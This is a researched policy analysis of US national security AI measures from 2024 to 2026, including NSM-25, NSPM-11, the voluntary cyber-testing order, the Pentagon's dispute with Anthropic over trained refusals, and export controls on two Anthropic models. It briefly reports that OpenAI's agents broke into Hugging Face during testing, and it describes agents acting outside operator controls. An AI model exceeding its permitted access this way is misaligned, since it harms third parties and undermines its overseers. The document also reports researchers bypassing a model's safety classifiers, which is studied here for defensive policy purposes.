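- The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks.
- The Department of Energy, mainly through its nuclear security agency, was to seek a way to test for nuclear and radiological risks, also within 120 days. It would then evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.
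- Energy, Homeland Security and the Institute had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks. Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project that would provide expertise and facilities.

Agencies had to share their results with the Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Biden left it to the agency that wanted to use a model to judge whether it was fit for the government's own national security work. The Institute had no part in that judgment.

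### What the framework forbade

Biden also ordered a set of rules for the agencies' own use of AI and required the NSC's Deputies Committee to approve it. The NSC published the rules alongside the memorandum, according to Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024). Under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), agencies could not use AI to

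- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion
- detect a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone
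- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervision
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove humans from actions critical to the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons

The second and third items added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful. The rules on casualty estimates and intelligence reports allowed these uses of AI under certain conditions. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governed autonomous weapons.

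Agencies could use AI for a second group of "high-impact" purposes if they took precautions. For example, a military agency that wanted to use facial recognition on live video to help troops detain suspects first had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the software in realistic conditions and arrange human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these steps for up to a year if that step created an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and could then renew the waiver. The waiver had to be reported to the National Security Advisor within three days, but the Advisor had no stated power to overrule it.

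### How the NSC was to follow up

The Deputies Committee would review the framework periodically and approve any changes. Departments had to send their own AI guidance to the National Security Advisor before issuing it. The Advisor had to hold a meeting at least once a year to make the guidance more consistent. Agencies had to submit a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses of AI.

Several departments, including Defense, Commerce and Energy, were to report to the President through the National Security Advisor within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. The Institute's yearly summary of its findings on frontier models and Energy's assessment of nuclear risks were also to reach the President through the Advisor. The NSC would therefore have learned a good deal about private companies' models, but only if the companies agreed to testing.

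The schedule left most of this to the next President. Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, before any of the testing deadlines. The first yearly reports were due in July 2025, two months after Trump and Rubio began cutting the NSC staff. NSM-25 formally stayed in force until June 2026.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses the Biden memorandum of burdening agencies with ideological mandates and fostering dangerous dependence on single vendors. The charge about vendors does not match the text of NSM-25, in which Biden told officials to simplify purchasing so that more companies could compete, but it may describe what agencies did in practice.

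Trump kept human responsibility for the use of AI, general protections for civil liberties, and the requirement that agencies test the systems they adopt. He also kept Directive 3000.09 but told the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, to update it within 90 days.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for voluntary testing of developers' models | AI Safety Institute | None named |
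| Limits on agencies' use of AI | Nine prohibited uses and extra checks on high-impact uses | General ban on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance; detailed policy due in 90 days |
| Computing power | Support for government, academic and private facilities | Roadmap for national security agencies |
| Protection of models | Intelligence work and scrutiny of foreign investment | Partnerships with willing companies |
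| Vendors' control over government systems | No specific rule | Vendors must not be able to disable them |
| National Security Advisor | Receives regular reports and convenes departments | Receives waiver reports, gives advice and reviews one strategy |

The list of prohibited uses has no direct replacement. The new governance policy and a classified annex, both due by September 3, 2026, could restore parts of the list, but Trump did not tell officials to do so. The Office of Management and Budget, which runs the federal budget process, and the Committee on National Security Systems, a separate body from the NSC, are responsible for writing the policy.

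Commentators disagree about how much the 2026 memorandum changed. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in his assessment, which appears alongside Nguyen's in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. EPIC has the better case on surveillance and immigration, where a promise to obey the law replaced specific prohibitions. Horowitz's description fits military command and autonomous weapons better.

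Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the memorandum as a cautious turn from Trump's 2025 policies, partly because of its testing requirements. NSM-25 had already set such requirements.

### The duties in the 2026 memorandum

Trump gave the National Security Advisor no project to lead. Agency heads who exempt a vendor from the rules on contracts must report it to the Advisor within 30 days. The Office of Personnel Management must consult the Advisor as it sets up a reserve of outside AI experts. The Advisor is also one of four officials who review a strategy on AI security before publication. The agencies doing the work, not the Advisor, had to meet the October 3, 2026 deadline for the reserve and the strategy.

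The President's science adviser has a larger role than the National Security Advisor, with a part in seven provisions compared with three. The NSC and its Deputies Committee do not appear in the text. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISI and BIS.

#### The compute roadmap

The science adviser and the budget director had 90 days to write a roadmap for giving all national security agencies enough advanced computing power. The roadmap should include high-security facilities for running future AI systems and a range for testing AI intended for national security use, both of which depend on money from Congress.

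Trump's roadmap covers the government's own computing needs, while Biden also addressed computing outside the government. He told defense and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when they built new facilities, but he also wanted to share computing power with universities and speed up permits for AI infrastructure in general.

#### Protection from theft and copying

The Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. Trump singled out malicious distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without needing the original model's weights.

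Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet a company's staff, test its defenses and improve security at its data centers. A developer has good reason to accept, since it cannot easily learn on its own which foreign intelligence service is targeting it. However, a company with poor security can decline the help and leave its security unchanged.

#### Testing

Trump required the national security agencies to test the security and reliability of the AI they use. The Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods. Biden also had agencies test the AI they planned to use. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, is therefore only partly right in writing that the administration has brought testing in-house after Biden sent it through a civilian standards body. The larger change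 is that NSPM-11 has no program for testing models before public release, a subject Trump addressed in his executive order of June 2.

### The vendor clause and the dispute with Anthropic

NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

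The wording leaves unclear whether an agency can approve only modifications to a model or also a shutdown. The fact sheet applies approval to both, so an agency could let a developer switch off a model that an intruder had tampered with. If approval covers only modifications, the developer should not be able to shut the model down at all.

As far as the law permits, an agency must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It may do so for default, which means the company broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them.

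Trump did not name Anthropic, but Horowitz calls the company's dispute with the Pentagon the "obvious subtext". Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for defense users allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

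#### The two positions

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough to limit surveillance, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

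The Pentagon maintained that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, without private vendors dictating how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Commanders, unlike software companies, answer to an elected President for the use of force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

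The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, but not to further penalize a company for declining to sell on the Pentagon's terms. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to those terms. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

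Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

#### The two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She found that once the government installed Claude in a national security system, Anthropic had no access to the model, could not directly see how the Pentagon used it, and could not enforce the company's terms by technical means. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

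On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. The majority also found that the company's good intentions did not matter under that law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

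Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a model already in government hands, while the majority in Washington considered what the company might build into the model beforehand. The majority's concern is technically sound, since training determines what a model refuses to do. But it could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic made a similar objection in its October 13 petition for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

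The government opposed the petition on November 18, and as of November 20 the full appeals court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies may use Claude.

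NSPM-11 would not clearly settle a similar dispute. A vendor with no access to an installed model cannot disable it remotely, so Anthropic may already have met that part of the clause. An agency could argue that trained refusals "prevent use" of a system. The clause does not mention limits that a vendor openly writes into a contract, the kind that started the original dispute.

### How far a memorandum reaches

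A memorandum affects companies only indirectly, most strongly through contracts. Without any new regulation, an agency that buys a model can require security measures, tests and notice of changes, and can stop paying if the vendor doesn't comply. Trump used contracts mainly to keep models available to the government, but an agency could also use them to require better protection for a developer's model weights.

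Contract terms cover only what the government buys. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a separate version, Claude Gov, which had different safeguards and more permissive terms than the public product, and it could change either version without changing the other. A company can also give up the sale, as Anthropic was prepared to do. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but it presented evidence that the designation could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most of the pressure came from the effect on other customers. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to order defense contractors to cut all ties with the company.

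Agencies can also offer a company something it wants, such as access to threat intelligence, or persuade it to cooperate, as the AI Safety Institute had to do. A memorandum can have more force when the president uses it to tell a body with legal power over companies how to use that power. Biden did this when he told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to AI training techniques. Trump gave no comparable instruction in NSPM-11.

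A President can revoke a predecessor's memorandum. Trump ended NSM-25 with a single sentence and did not need approval from Congress or a period of public comment. Contract terms may last longer, because a signed agreement stays in force until the parties change or end it.

NSM-25 provides the best evidence that the NSC has overseen frontier AI. Under it, the National Security Advisor was to receive test results on private models, sometimes before their release, and regular reports on the risks. But the NSC could not require a test or delay a release. The measures it could enforce, such as the list of prohibited uses, applied to agencies. The framework expressly excluded regulation of AI use outside the government, and AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies the memorandum as applying primarily to government.

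The NSC oversaw the government's use of AI and collected information about the companies' models. NSPM-11 weakened both functions by ending the yearly reports and giving much of the coordination to the science adviser and the budget office. The NSC also had a part in the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, but that rule binds companies because BIS issued it under an export control statute.

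## The June 2026 order on voluntary testing before release

Three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers voluntary testing of commercial models before their developers release them. The memorandum does not address such testing. The tests concern only whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, and the order also includes measures to make those networks harder to attack.

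Trump had planned to sign a broader version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several technology executives had objected to the draft. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, while the final order gives it at most 30. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Michelle Nie considers the 90 days a likely point of contention. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that burdensome rules would slow the United States in its race with China.

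### From the benchmark to the release

According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
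2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can improve security, especially in critical infrastructure.

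A benchmark is a set of tasks on which evaluators score every model. In cybersecurity, a typical task is to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The benchmark used under the order is classified, so a developer cannot tell on its own whether a model is covered. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, a developer could estimate the number of training operations and compare it with a published threshold.

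James Sanders, a CNAS researcher, notes that a fixed threshold would cover more models over time, as a fixed compute threshold does. A rising threshold would keep covering only the most advanced models, even if older ones remained dangerous. Secrecy gives the agency more freedom to adjust the threshold, but outsiders have to trust its judgment.

The order's wording ties the 30 days to the release to trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public on September 15, the government could have access from August 2, 30 days before the banks and 44 days before the public. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this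 period.

Trump did not specify what happens if the tests reveal a serious danger. The government can share its assessment with the developer, but the order gives it no power to demand changes or delay the release. Trump also stated that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. He did not explain how a company and the government should settle a disagreement about whether a model is covered, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS expects this gap to cause friction.

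#### Trusted partners and the clearinghouse

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and early access gives defenders a head start on repairs. The order does not define "trusted partners", so it is unclear whether allied governments qualify. Chilukuri notes that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, had only just received access to Anthropic's Mythos model when Trump signed the order.

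Trump also told the Treasury to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to join. It would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help decide which to repair first. For example, if several banks found the same flaw in a widely used program, the clearinghouse could verify it once for all of them and help distribute the patch.

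Funding for the clearinghouse is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget. CISA, which must help critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, has lost about a third of its staff since 2025, according to CNAS. Chilukuri doubts that rural hospitals and local utilities, many of them a decade behind on basic security, could fix flaws as fast as new models would find them.

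### Who does the work

The table lists the order's main tasks. Where Trump assigned a task to a department "through" one of its agencies, the table names the agency.

| Task | Leads | Consulted or coordinating | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None named | July 2 |
| Defend Pentagon systems | Secretary of War | None named | July 2 |
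| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies and widen access to cyber tools | CISA | Budget director, National Security Advisor, National Cyber Director | July 2 |
| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for finding software flaws with AI | Budget director | National Cyber Director, CISA | July 2 |
| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | None named | August 1 |
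| Develop the benchmark and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, National Institute of Standards and Technology | August 1 |
| Set the threshold for covered models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, other Pentagon officials | August 1 |
| Prioritize prosecution of AI-assisted computer crime | Attorney General | None named | No date |

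#### The part of the NSC

Trump did not mention the NSC in the order. He named the National Security Advisor once, as one of three officials whom Homeland Security must consult on the directives for civilian agencies. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also includes the Advisor in that group. Horizon's guide matches the text in giving the NSC no role, but the Congressional Research Service lists both the NSC and the Advisor under those directives.

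The Advisor can ask the NSC staff for help with that consultation, which may be why the Congressional Research Service listed both. Neither the council nor the Advisor has a stated role in the benchmark, the threshold or the framework, but the three lead bodies must coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so NSC staff could join the discussions informally.

The National Cyber Director has a part in five of the nine tasks, including all the work on testing models. For the benchmark and framework, the director represents the White House Chief of Staff. Daniel Remler of CNAS expects continuing friction because Trump divided the leadership among economic and security agencies, and wants the Chief of Staff to keep coordinating them. Congress created the NSC to do that kind of coordination, but in this order Trump gave it to another White House office.

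### Why CAISI has no stated role

Until 2026, CAISI was the main federal office testing frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favors limited government. Their agreements gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release, although the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, more companies agreed to give the government access, including Google and Microsoft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

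CAISI announced new agreements that spring but was soon told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Asked about the order, a White House spokesperson said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's plans. The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence.

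The administration has therefore given no public reason for leaving CAISI out of the lead bodies. Trump's focus on cyberattacks and secret tests partly explains his choice of the NSA, which has hacking experts and staff cleared for classified work. It does not explain CAISI's exclusion, since the Treasury is a lead body despite having no comparable record of testing models. Remler calls the omission a mystery and worries that putting an intelligence agency in charge will discourage allies from adopting American technology. CAISI can still contribute through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the lead bodies must consult.

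CAISI was also in a weak position. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Independent en Español, reports that CAISI hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency took over temporarily. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

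By October the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* connects the change to an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress the center's findings to please technology companies. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money.

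The center still does technical work with the NSA and CISA. On October 16 the three published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the practices cover significant actions that break the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. They include being able to shut such an agent down quickly and restricting its access to the internet. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on the center's own secure tests of frontier models, so the center still has a role in evaluation, although the order gives it no formal one.

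### A finished framework that nobody outside has read

A White House official confirmed in August that the framework was final and that companies would get a briefing, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the August 4 briefing. Semafor expected the framework to resemble tests already under way.

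It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

The list of participants is also secret. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies involved. The order does not require companies to disclose their participation or the test results. It is therefore unclear which developers have submitted models under the framework, or whether a review has led any of them to change a model or its release date.

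Clearer evidence of government influence comes from before the framework was ready. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. OpenAI restricted the release at the government's request more than a month before the framework's deadline, although no license was required.

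### Arguments for classified, voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can start quickly. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, whereas BIS took almost a year after Biden's order to propose its reporting rule and apparently never finished it. Agencies can also update a voluntary test as models improve without going to Congress. The James Madison Institute makes a similar argument for having companies share new models with the government a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. But the Institute recommended CAISI for this work, so its argument supports voluntary tests but not the move to the NSA or the secrecy. A later President can also quickly end a process set up this way.

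Access to secrets is a better reason to involve the NSA. Its staff can compare a model's methods with what they know about foreign hackers and about flaws that aren't yet publicly known. If the test questions were published, developers could train their models on the answers, and scores would no longer be a good measure of a model's real ability. Sanders accepts that evaluators often keep questions secret, but notes that they routinely publish their methods and results, even for cyber risks. The need for secret questions therefore does not justify keeping the whole process secret.

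Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to cooperate. A developer takes a commercial risk when it hands over an unreleased model, and the order calls for protecting its intellectual property and guarding against insider leaks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that participants may benefit from working more closely with security agencies but may also face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Collecting these details in government systems also gives spies a new target.

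It is hard to know how willingly developers cooperate. Caleb Withers of CNAS expects them to keep in mind how the government can reward or punish them, especially after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that a senior official said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate.

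### Objections and replies

#### Companies can decline

Chilukuri thinks the voluntary arrangement can work for a while but calls it untenable to let a few companies decide whether to consult the government before releasing the equivalent of cyber weapons. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers don't take part.

One legal reply, from Just Security, is that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licensing system without a statute, and he cited none that would allow one. Congress would have to pass a law to make tests mandatory.

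Others reply that the process is voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a licensing regime in practice and cites the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, although the two think tanks come from different sides of politics. The GPT-5.6 case shows that the administration could influence a major release, but it does not show that every developer would give in. A small developer that publishes its weights and has no federal contracts has less to lose by refusing than a company that sells to the government.

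Companies also have little protection against informal pressure. A statute would normally define which models need approval and let a developer challenge a refusal. Executive Order 14409 gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and a company that has not seen the framework cannot show that officials departed from it.

#### The tests cover only cyberattacks

The benchmark does not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Trump had good reason to start with cyberattacks, because models that could carry out advanced ones already existed and the government had experts who could judge them. But that does not explain leaving out biology, since Biden's 2024 memorandum had provided for classified tests of biological risks. CAISI can still test for these risks under its own agreements, but not under the order's framework.

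Another problem Sanders raises is that the period of government access depends on a planned release. Developers also use new models internally, such as in their own research, and the order might encourage them to do so more and release less. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while the company was testing them. A review tied to release might not have caught this in time.

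The order does let developers consult the government about models still under development, so they could offer access earlier. The October practices address failures during training and testing. In a separate accord in September 2026, several developers promised internal controls and outside auditors, the first due by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures are voluntary too, and they do not give the NSA access to a model that a company uses only internally.

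#### The public cannot judge the results

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects to secret criteria because tests should give the public independent evidence about a developer's safety claims. If nobody outside knows the criteria, people may suspect that political connections decided whether a company passed. The article accepts that officials should hide details that would help an attacker but sees no reason to keep the definition of a covered model secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

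Secrecy may also favor large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Semafor noted in August that a company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a published threshold would help developers design models to stay just below it, and that detailed results could show hostile governments which models are worth stealing. Those are good reasons to withhold scores and test questions. But the White House would reveal nothing about the benchmark by publishing the rules on who may take part, how the government protects a company's model, and how a company can dispute a decision.

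## The June 2026 export control letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two AI models that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut down both models for everyone for 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The two sides settled the matter by negotiation, and no court ruled on whether the controls were lawful.

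### From the release to the settlement

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

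Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, reports that Lutnick required a license before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, said the requirement would last until further notice, and did not explain why it was necessary. If using a model counts as receiving an export, Anthropic now needed a license to serve

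- a Canadian programmer in Toronto
- an American on a business trip to Paris, because the requirement covered every foreign destination as well as every foreign person
- a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's own San Francisco office.

Anthropic did not need a license to serve a U.S. citizen or permanent resident in Chicago, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Knowing a user's location would not have been enough, since a user in Chicago might be a foreign student. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It disabled both models worldwide that night and left its older models running.

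Talks began immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role, which Fortune (2026) reports helped reduce friction.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these partners, all American companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations Lutnick listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Everyone else still had no access to Mythos 5, and Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce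 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. As a condition, Anthropic had to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

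The exact terms of those commitments are not public. Anthropic published its own version, in which it promised to

- give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards before a broad release
- assign technical staff to work beside government testers
- report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly
- provide computing power for government testing and research.

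Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that had worried officials. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Conflicting accounts of the motive

#### A bypass of the safeguards

The best-documented explanation for the letter is a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirms that Commerce acted after the government learned of the report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

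The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. In its statements of June 12 and June 30, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied receiving this request. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

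Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. By June 30, Anthropic had added that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company maintained that this was still routine defensive work and reported that every other model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

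#### Access by a group linked to China

Some reports suggest that Commerce acted partly because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) warns that this account comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Semafor reports a somewhat different concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close ties to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

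Lutnick's letters are consistent with these reports but do not confirm them. On June 12 he cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence, and on June 26 he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that an item ends up with someone other than the approved recipient. The regulation required him to refer to diversion whatever his motive. The June 26 arrangement is slightly better evidence, because Commerce wanted to approve each recipient. That would address a worry about Anthropic's choice of partners but would not repair a classifier.

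#### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Others suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude without restrictions. That dispute is documented, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

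None of this shows that the quarrel caused the letter. The government was also pressing Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Anthropic, by contrast, received an order backed by criminal penalties. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had first turned down a request, that would explain the difference without any political motive. Judge Lin's August ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic concerned the Pentagon's measures and the President's ban on federal use, so it does not settle Commerce's motive.

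### Whether export law allowed the letter

Lutnick relied on the section of ECRA on emerging technologies (50 U.S.C. 4817) and the section of the EAR on military intelligence (section 744.22), according to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Even if one of these provisions supports a private letter, Commerce also has to show that a model is something export law controls and that letting someone use it is an export.

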